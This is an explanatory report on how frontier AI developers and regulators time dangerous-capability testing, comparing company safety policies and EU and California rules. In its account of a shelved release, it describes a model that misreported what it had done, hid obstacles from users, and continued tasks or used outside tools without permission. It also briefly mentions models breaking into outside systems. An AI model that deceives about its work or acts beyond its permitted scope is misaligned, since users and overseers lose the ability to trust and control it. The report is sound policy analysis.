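# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities at release

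## What is release-gated testing, and why is release the usual moment to test?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Developers test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, above all with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and for the ability to carry out AI research with little human help. Most of this testing happens around a model's public release. The developer runs its tests, studies the results, adds safeguards where it thinks they are needed, and then decides whether to release the model. Under this arrangement, called release-gated testing, the plan to release a model triggers the full set of tests, so a model that stays inside the company may never go through them.

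### What a full assessment contains

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some evaluations run automatically and finish quickly. Others take a long time and need specialists and volunteers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. It can look for a particular skill that experts think amateurs lack and would need to make a weapon, such as hands-on laboratory technique. Or it can have novices attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack from end to end, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates to measure how much the model helps.

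These approaches differ widely in price and strength of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated question sets often give an incomplete picture, while exercises in which experts play the attacker and trials with human participants take longer but give better evidence of real risk.

A full assessment combines all of these evaluations with expert judgment and a written risk analysis. The developer uses it to decide whether a model is safe enough. The public usually sees it as a system card, which the developer publishes alongside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a recent example, has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the making of better AI), threat modeling, and safeguards.

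The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

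Developers do not want to discover too late that a model has crossed a threshold, so they try to keep a safety margin between the model's measured ability and the threshold. The margin allows for growth before the next test and for measurement error, since tests tend to underestimate ability. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out.

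Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's capabilities through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training, and it can greatly change test results. On one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error in software. A project named Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools and organizes the work. The score rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several. These figures are from 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on scaffolds, though they called this very uncertain. Even so, a model that scores well below a dangerous level under weak elicitation may reach that level under stronger elicitation.

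### How release became the gate

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it gave early versions to outside specialists, including the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the independent non-profit METR. The team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines, acquire money and computing power, and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the team had tested earlier versions than the one the public received.

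In July 2023 many leading companies committed to a list of safety practices. A UK government paper on emerging processes for frontier AI safety includes model evaluations and red teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) among them. The purpose of evaluations was broad at that point. The paper presents them as a help with decisions about training and securing models as well as deploying them.

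The company policies that followed attached consequences to the test results and focused largely on release. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In an update before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described it as a living document that guides the safe deployment of its most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have published similar policies, in which the developer names the dangerous abilities in advance and ties safeguards to them.

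### One model from checkpoint to update

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a fair example of how much happens before the public sees a model. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points. Once a checkpoint is good enough to be useful, the developer can begin internal deployment, in which its own staff and systems use the model for practical work, before any public release or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in closed-off environments and deployment to customers.

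Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's internal evaluations had indicated that the model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On August 7 the company said it was pausing internal activities relating to Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and on August 18 the work was still on hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has a chapter on internal deployment and reports evaluations by two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research. So a model with possibly critical cyber abilities existed inside the company at least 27 days before customers could use it. OpenAI then planned an update for October, cancelled it, and released another in November.

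The table sets out the general sequence. Real projects are messier, since staff often use a model while the tests are still running.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Does a release test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A capable checkpoint exists | The researchers who train it | No, unless the developer chooses to test early |
| Internal deployment | Employees and the company's automated systems | Only if the tests finish before this use begins |
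| Full assessment | The developer's testers, often alongside other staff | Yes |
| Access window | Government bodies and other outside testers | Yes |
| Public release | Customers, including malicious ones | Yes, for the version under test and the elicitation methods of that day |
| Updates and new tools | The same public | Only if the change triggers another assessment |

A release test therefore covers the middle rows of the table. It measures one version at one time, and the developer relies on the result for as long as that version stays in use. Even the "yes" beside public release needs its qualification because, as the GPT-4 Turbo figures show, someone may build a better scaffold the following month.

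### The case for testing at release

Tests are most accurate late in development. An early checkpoint can be a poor guide to the finished model, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark might not be informative before fine-tuning, the later training that prepares a raw model for use. Safeguards such as trained refusals also take their final form late, and nobody can test them properly before then. A long expert study of a checkpoint that the company is about to replace would occupy scarce specialists, and its results would soon be out of date.

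Release also changes who can use the model. Before release, its users are employees whom the company knows by name. Afterwards, anyone with an account can use it, and some of those people will try to misuse it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues against relying heavily on release tests, but agrees that they can prevent many harms of this kind. Examples include cybercrime through a developer's API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model) and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. METR considers such testing likely necessary for responsible development, but not sufficient.

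Testing before release also gives evaluators a head start over attackers, an advantage that follows from what Barnett and Thiergart write about misuse. A misuse test is reassuring only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Before release, the evaluators have the model and the attackers do not, unless someone has stolen it. Evaluators can also work with a version that has had no safety training, or fine-tune a copy to bring out dangerous skills. The head start shrinks when the public gets access, and it almost disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators did.

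Nobody can recall published weights. Copies spread to private machines, and their owners can train the safeguards away. This alone is a nearly decisive reason to test open-weight models before release. The reason is weaker for a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw the model and stop further misuse through those servers, though it cannot take back what users have already learned or built.

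Someone also needs the authority to refuse a release, and refusing is still fairly easy before launch. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Refusing before launch loses the company some time and revenue, while withdrawing the model three months later breaks the products that customers have built on it. A launch decision also creates a clear record of who approved what, unlike a gradual spread of internal use.

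A planned release date helps outside testers prepare. A government institute or small non-profit cannot keep its cyber and biology specialists idle until a model arrives. If it knows roughly when to expect one, it can reserve staff, prepare test environments and settle legal terms. However, developers set the date to suit their commercial plans, which may not leave enough time to finish a slow test or investigate a surprising result.

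This is a strong case, and it explains why developers and outside testers settled on release. The reasons concern the accuracy of the test, the size of the audience, and the convenience of the people who must run the tests or act on the results. They are good reasons to test at release, but they do not establish that a model is harmless before then.

### The comparison with ordinary products

That further belief is easier to understand by comparison with consumer safety. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards, and put medical devices through clinical trials before selling them. METR uses these examples to explain the appeal of testing AI models before release. In each case, the main risk is to the person who buys or uses the product. A car with a dangerous fuel tank can sit in the factory for years without hurting the public, so inspecting it before it leaves is enough.

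Applying the comparison to AI assumes that the risk begins with the customer. In METR's version, the comparison holds only if most of the risk comes from malicious end users or mass adoption. METR rejects this assumption for powerful models because thieves, insiders or the model itself might cause harm before release. It prefers a comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict precautions apply long before deployment.

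How badly the product comparison fails depends on what the model can do. If a model's only dangerous ability is explaining a poison to strangers, it poses little danger until strangers can use it, so testing just before release is about right, unless the model is stolen. But a model that can break into computer networks could do harm during its own tests, because the company's systems may connect to outside networks. OpenAI has moved some way toward this view. In the August 18 update that Infosecurity Magazine describes, the company said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its pause of internal work on Astra would make no sense if the danger began only at release.

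The comparison with medicine supports several checks rather than a single gate. Regulators review a new drug before the first volunteer takes it, again as the trials grow, and again before sale, which is the best-known check. They keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

A release gate is only useful if it sometimes stops a release, as one did in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex that October. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the plan. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation the same day.

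In internal alignment tests, which check whether a model follows human intent, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which does not identify them.

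The same model had become less prone to "laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping a model within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That suggests, but does not prove, that the new fault and the improvement had a common source, since training that rewards persistence may also reward continuing when the model should have asked.

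This is fairly good evidence that a release gate can work. The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a flagship product, and Free Press Journal describes it as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, and its chief executive had just endorsed calls for slower development, so the pressure to ship may have been weaker than usual. All the public evidence also comes from OpenAI's own tests and Jain's statements, and the press reports contain no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

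The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed concerned its propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do, so this case is also not an example of a capability threshold stopping a release. The alignment evaluations in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* are of this type. They check, for instance, whether a model gets around explicit restrictions, hides obstacles from the user or exceeds its permissions. A model can do well on all of these and still be able to help a determined attacker, or do badly without being any more capable than the version already on sale.

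OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the base model, and Digital Trends reported that the work could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not specify whether the new version was developed from the 6.1 base model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of the test results: the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This closely resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much better the released model is than the canceled one.

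### Where a release test does not reach

Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Two standards are reasonable if the risks differ that much, but they also allow work inside the company to continue on a model that falls short of the release standard. Internal use is the first large gap in release-gated testing, because employees and automated systems may rely on a model for weeks or months before it gets a full assessment, if it ever gets one.

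The intervals between assessments are also uneven. The system cards of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 are 75 days apart, but a release gate does not require assessments to be that frequent. If a developer postpones its next launch, its next full assessment is delayed too, even as the models in its laboratory keep improving.

Developers also release minor versions of a model, such as updates, smaller variants and retrained editions, without presenting them as a new generation. A company may decide that a quick comparison with an already tested model is enough for these. Each decision can look sensible at the time, even as new versions differ more and more from the last fully assessed model.

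## What do developers' safety policies say triggers a new assessment?

A developer's own safety policy is the first thing that determines whether a new version gets a full assessment or only a quick comparison. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that AI companies had published by December of that year. METR found commitments about when or how often to evaluate in nine of them, and lists none for the AI developers Cohere and xAI or the chip maker NVIDIA.

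Four kinds of events can trigger a new assessment: a planned release, a change in the model's capability, the passage of a set period of time, or the model reaching a certain stage of development. Many companies first run a quick, mostly automated test and carry out a full assessment only if the result calls for one.

Anthropic appears twice in the table because it replaced its rule in February 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the other entries follow the wording METR quoted in December 2025. "None" means the clauses on timing contain no trigger of that type.

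| Developer | Release | Change in capability | Elapsed time | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | None | Fourfold growth in effective compute since the last full assessment | Six months of accumulated improvements | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | Only together with release or internal use | A report on its models every three to six months | Internal use of a model with significantly greater risks |
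| OpenAI | Every frontier model it plans to release; major changes in how people can use a model | Unexpectedly large gains in an update; agentic systems that advance the frontier | None | A checkpoint during development, if forecasts justify it |
| Google DeepMind | First external deployment | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | None | Automated tests, for example after a training run |
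| Microsoft | Light check before deployment | Deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities | Light check at least every six months | Light checks during and after pre-training |
| Naver | None | Sixfold increase in performance | Every quarter, as a goal | None |
| Amazon | Before deployment of a new frontier model | Before major updates that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | "Ongoing", with no interval | During training |
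| Meta | None | Further tests if the first results are strong enough | None | First checkpoint |
| Magic | Before release of a model that beats the best at coding | More than 50% on a coding benchmark | None | End of a training run |
| G42 | None | In-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous ability | None | Throughout the model's life |

All nine policies, as METR quoted them, include a change in capability as a trigger for a new assessment. Seven include a stage of development, five include release and three include a fixed interval. This is surprising if release is supposed to be the usual trigger. However, the count for release may be too low, because a company may mention it elsewhere in its policy, and several of the "stage of development" entries lead only to a lighter evaluation.

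### New models, updates and changed conditions

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report already deals with the risks at that threshold. It gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself, usually with tools) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant ones that only OpenAI uses
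- any significant change in the conditions of use that makes the existing reports out of date, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights or adding major features
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability

Only the rule for frontier models depends on a planned release. The rule for agentic systems extends to internal use, and the rule on conditions of use covers a model that becomes more dangerous without further training. This can happen because new tools alone can greatly improve a model's performance, as the Naptime result showed.

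The general test and the examples may conflict. Suppose OpenAI has already written a report on its safeguards for models with High cyber capability, and a new model will probably reach High but no higher level. Read literally, the general test might exclude the new model because the existing report covers the risk, but the examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

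The framework also covers models still in development. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before external release, the company selects a suitable checkpoint and applies the framework to it. This may be the document's most important exception to tying tests to release, but it depends on OpenAI forecasting correctly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, criticizes the company for hardly mentioning forecasting after promising more in the previous version.

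Even a covered model may not get a full assessment. Before deployment, OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests it calls Scalable Evaluations, which have warning scores set in advance. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further work is necessary. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or testing by outsiders. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because its pace of releases has increased, and that periodic deep dives should check whether those tests are still reliable.

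If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High, it assumes that smaller variants of that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. These variants are versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less numerical precision in the weights). The assumption covers only variants of models below High, so it should apply to fewer versions as OpenAI's main models pass that level.

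Google DeepMind distinguishes more clearly between a new model and its later versions. According to its framework, as quoted by METR, the company conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, because the company says a material change may undermine its earlier argument that the risks were acceptable. To detect such a change, it runs capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, on various candidate versions, for example when a training run ends.

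Google DeepMind's duty to reassess later versions of a model ends when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Under this clause, a developer could keep selling an older model and giving it new tools without a further assessment, though the clause makes sense if users move to the new model and the old one stops changing. Amazon sets no such end point. It promises to evaluate new frontier models during training and before deployment, and to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their underlying capabilities. Amazon therefore has to decide whether an update requires re-evaluation before it knows the update's actual effect.

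### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the most precise rules in the industry. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. The model was notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, which Anthropic defined as an increase of four times or more in effective compute.
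2. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, using three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. If a model met neither condition, Anthropic's policy was that "no further testing is necessary". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

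The best feature of Anthropic's rule was that it compared each model with the last one to receive a full assessment, so small updates could add up to trigger a new one. If each update had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would have about five times that of the last fully assessed model. That exceeds the fourfold threshold, so the company would have to assess it. If Anthropic had compared each update only with its immediate predecessor, none would have reached the threshold.

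The six-month condition covered improvements that need little extra training. Anthropic used calendar time because, as it admitted in the policy, it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. This condition probably triggered a new assessment more often than the fourfold condition did. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an example of a baseline rate. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, which is longer than the six-month limit.

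Anthropic wrote that it cared about performance on tests in dangerous fields, but its compute condition defined the necessary improvement by a measure of what goes into training. The two usually rise together, though a small amount of well-chosen training in biology or hacking could greatly improve a dangerous skill without raising effective compute much. The preliminary tests might detect the improvement, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then act, but the fourfold threshold would not require a new assessment.

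Keeping to fixed numbers also proved difficult. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures to fully follow the first version, which it had disclosed in October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The first version had also called for evaluations with a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, and it said its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is believable for the three-day delay. The buffer problem is more serious, because a developer that cannot measure its safety margin does not know how long it can safely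 wait before the next assessment.

### What replaced it in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, drops the fourfold and six-month conditions. The company now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, on a schedule separate from releases. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any model it releases that it considers "significantly more capable" than earlier models. Anthropic gives no number for that description, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether a model meets it.

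Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in its most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, it compares the new model with all models whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. Each new system card can therefore raise the standard that the next model has to exceed, so a series of releases could become far more capable in total without any of them counting as significantly more capable than the one before. That does little harm if every system card contains a thorough analysis, but the advantage of the old rule's fixed comparison is lost if a card mostly consists of an argument that the model resembles its predecessor.

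Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed before. That determination may come well after staff begin using the model. The risks that counted for this purpose in version 3.0 of its policy included chemical and biological weapons, but version 3.4 counts only high-stakes misalignment (a model working against its operators' intentions where that could do great damage) and automated research.

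Anthropic's rule now mostly specifies when to publish instead of when to test. The company still promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, including through capability evaluations, and it could hardly write an honest analysis without them. But outsiders can no longer check a model's effective compute or the date of its last assessment against a stated trigger.

Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, is more sympathetic and argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. Both have a point. Anthropic missed its own deadline and then lengthened the interval, which does not show that the deadline was useless. But it also had a real difficulty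 with the tests themselves. Two weeks before the rewrite, it said that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Exact numbers for when to test do not help much if the tests no longer give a clear answer.

### Calendars, checkpoints and benchmark scores

Of the other developers, Microsoft has the clearest fixed interval. METR reports that Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during pre-training (the first and largest phase of training), after pre-training and before deployment, then repeats it at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. This is a light check, and a model gets a deeper assessment only if the check finds frontier capabilities.

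Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, since larger systems usually perform better. Three months is the shortest interval in METR's comparison, but Naver applies it to the risk of losing control of a system, not to misuse.

Meta's first assessment is triggered by a stage of development, when it runs an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint. If the model performs well enough on the relevant capabilities, Meta then tests whether it would enable someone to carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. Testing early gives Meta time to prepare, but the Frontier Model Forum warned that benchmarks may reveal little before fine-tuning, so a model that looks harmless at this point may need the same tests again later.

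Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, uses a benchmark score as its trigger. If one of its models exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before substantial further development or public release. If the evaluations are not ready by then, it promises to halt further development. METR places Magic among the companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model, which explains why the trigger applies only once. After a model has passed 50%, the score cannot be used to determine when the next assessment is due.

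G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, also begins with benchmarks. It presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have already found to be safe.

### How much depends on a few words

Most of these triggers contain no numbers. Google DeepMind asks whether an increase is "material", OpenAI asks whether an advance is "substantial" and a risk "plausible", and Amazon asks whether an update could "meaningfully" enhance a model. These words would matter if, for example, an update raised a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks from 40% to 48%, four months after the model's last full assessment.

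- At Google DeepMind, somebody would have to decide whether eight percentage points is a material increase.
- At OpenAI, the answer could depend on whether staff had predicted the gain, since the example about incremental updates covers "unexpectedly significant" increases.
- Naver would not have seen a sixfold increase, but if it had met its goal it would have evaluated the system a month earlier anyway.
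- Under Anthropic's old rule, nothing would have been due yet unless effective compute had grown fourfold. Two months later a full assessment would have been due, however small the gain.

The vague word "plausible" favors testing, because a developer has to act on a mere possibility. "Material" and "substantial" let a developer wait until somebody establishes that a change is large. A developer can also decide in advance how a vague word applies. SC Media reported that OpenAI would treat all its future models as though they could reach High cyber capability. This leaves little room to argue, at least for cybersecurity, that a new model has no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold.

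Vague wording doesn't necessarily indicate bad faith. A fixed eight-point threshold would be a poor rule, since an eight-point gain might mean nothing on one benchmark but reflect a new class of attack on another. The larger problem is that the developer decides whether a change is large enough to require an assessment. None of the trigger clauses that METR quotes gives that decision to an outside body, and a decision not to assess leaves outsiders little to examine afterwards.

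Two companies name the people responsible. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group resolves ambiguous cases. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on interpreting the policy. The officer and the chief executive both approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can also request an external review. Most policies offer less than this, but the trust's review still comes after someone has decided that a report or analysis is due.

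*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is much more pessimistic about such arrangements. It predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and that an objection from the Safety Advisory Group or the board would probably fail. The writer is a harsh critic, and the post gives no example of an overruled objection. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the prediction, although the public does not know who first objected to that release or whether anybody resisted cancelling it.

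### Is release really the default?

Developers' published test results are tied much more closely to release than their policies are. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release and said it had done so for six earlier ones, including o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Its 2026 system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 carry those models' release dates. Anthropic notes that its system cards accompany each new model but its Risk Reports do not.

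But a publication date shows only that a developer had finished its tests by then, not what caused it to begin them. There is better evidence for Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion about the model's cyber abilities only the night before, after a few days of evaluations. OpenAI therefore had a serious result, and acted on it, weeks before it published the document that the public would normally treat as the assessment.

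Outsiders also learn little from system cards about models that are never released. If OpenAI had never planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, they might not have heard of its failed tests. Testing seems to happen at release partly because that is when developers publish the results.

Anthropic's late evaluations of 2024 had a calendar deadline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. This rise in capability triggered the report on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on February 10, 2026, after that model's system card. Anthropic published only an external version of the report, so an internal one may well have existed before the launch.

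Release is the usual time to publish an assessment, and for OpenAI's covered models it is also the deadline for completing the required tests. The evidence does not show that developers test only then. The critic of OpenAI's framework claims that the company has rushed evaluations in the past to finish them without delaying deployment. The critic argues that a company unwilling to delay would do better to keep a safety margin than to fit every test into the days before launch.

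OpenAI has begun to move its trigger toward training. Its 2025 framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level, but OpenAI had not yet done so when Astra came close enough that it could not rule out that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the new version would bring the company's safeguards together across training and deployment. By November, OpenAI was describing a safety review before each move from research to internal use to release.

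OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice at the time. If OpenAI makes this a binding rule, the decision to continue training will trigger an assessment even for a model it never intends to release.

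## What does the law require at release, before it and after it?

Anthropic could drop its fourfold and six-month triggers in February 2026 because it had set them itself, but developers cannot change laws as easily. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

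The EU and California both impose duties on developers when they release a model. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must determine that a model's risks are acceptable before selling it. California mostly requires a developer to disclose how it manages the risks and then follow the practices it disclosed.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules on models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, which could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

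The earliest duty comes well before release. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's computing needs before its main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate and the method used. The Commission therefore learns early that a very large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

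The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides that detail, in a safety chapter drafted by independent experts. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

The Commission still expects a company that refuses to sign the Code to prove its compliance with the Act by other means, such as by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. Such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. If a signatory breaks the Act, the Commission may set a lower fine because of the Code commitments the company has kept.

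### Light tests along the way, a full assessment before sale

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires two levels of assessment. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it has set in advance. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power the model uses when it runs, or the model's tools and permissions. If the results are worrying or a serious incident occurs, the developer examines the model more broadly or carries out a full assessment.

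In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer must complete a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, although it may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

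Release is therefore the only point before sale at which every signatory must carry out a full assessment. Earlier testing depends on trigger points that the developer chooses, and Measure 1.2 sets no minimum number. One company might test every month and another only when pre-training ends. However, each must justify its choice in a written safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. This improves on the company policies because an outsider can at least read and question the reasoning.

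The AI Office sees the assessment results rather late. A signatory must give the office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, and the company supplies an interim report, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. The report contains the evaluation results, a description of the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could help officials judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation, but customers may already have been using the model for three weeks by then.

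### When the EU requires another look

After release, a signatory must update its report under Measure 7.6 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. The examples in the Code include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, such as through further training, new tools or more computing power
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
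- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- better testing methods, or other developments, that cast serious doubt on the earlier assessment

The last example could apply to a model the developer has not changed. If someone else built a much better scaffold for it, such as Naptime for GPT-4 Turbo, the old assessment would be out of date, and the developer would have a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version.

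Under Measure 7.6, a developer must also give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (its tools and permissions) have not changed, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The six-month deadline may seldom matter to a company that releases as often as OpenAI, but it matters more to one that keeps a model on sale for a year and improves it in small steps.

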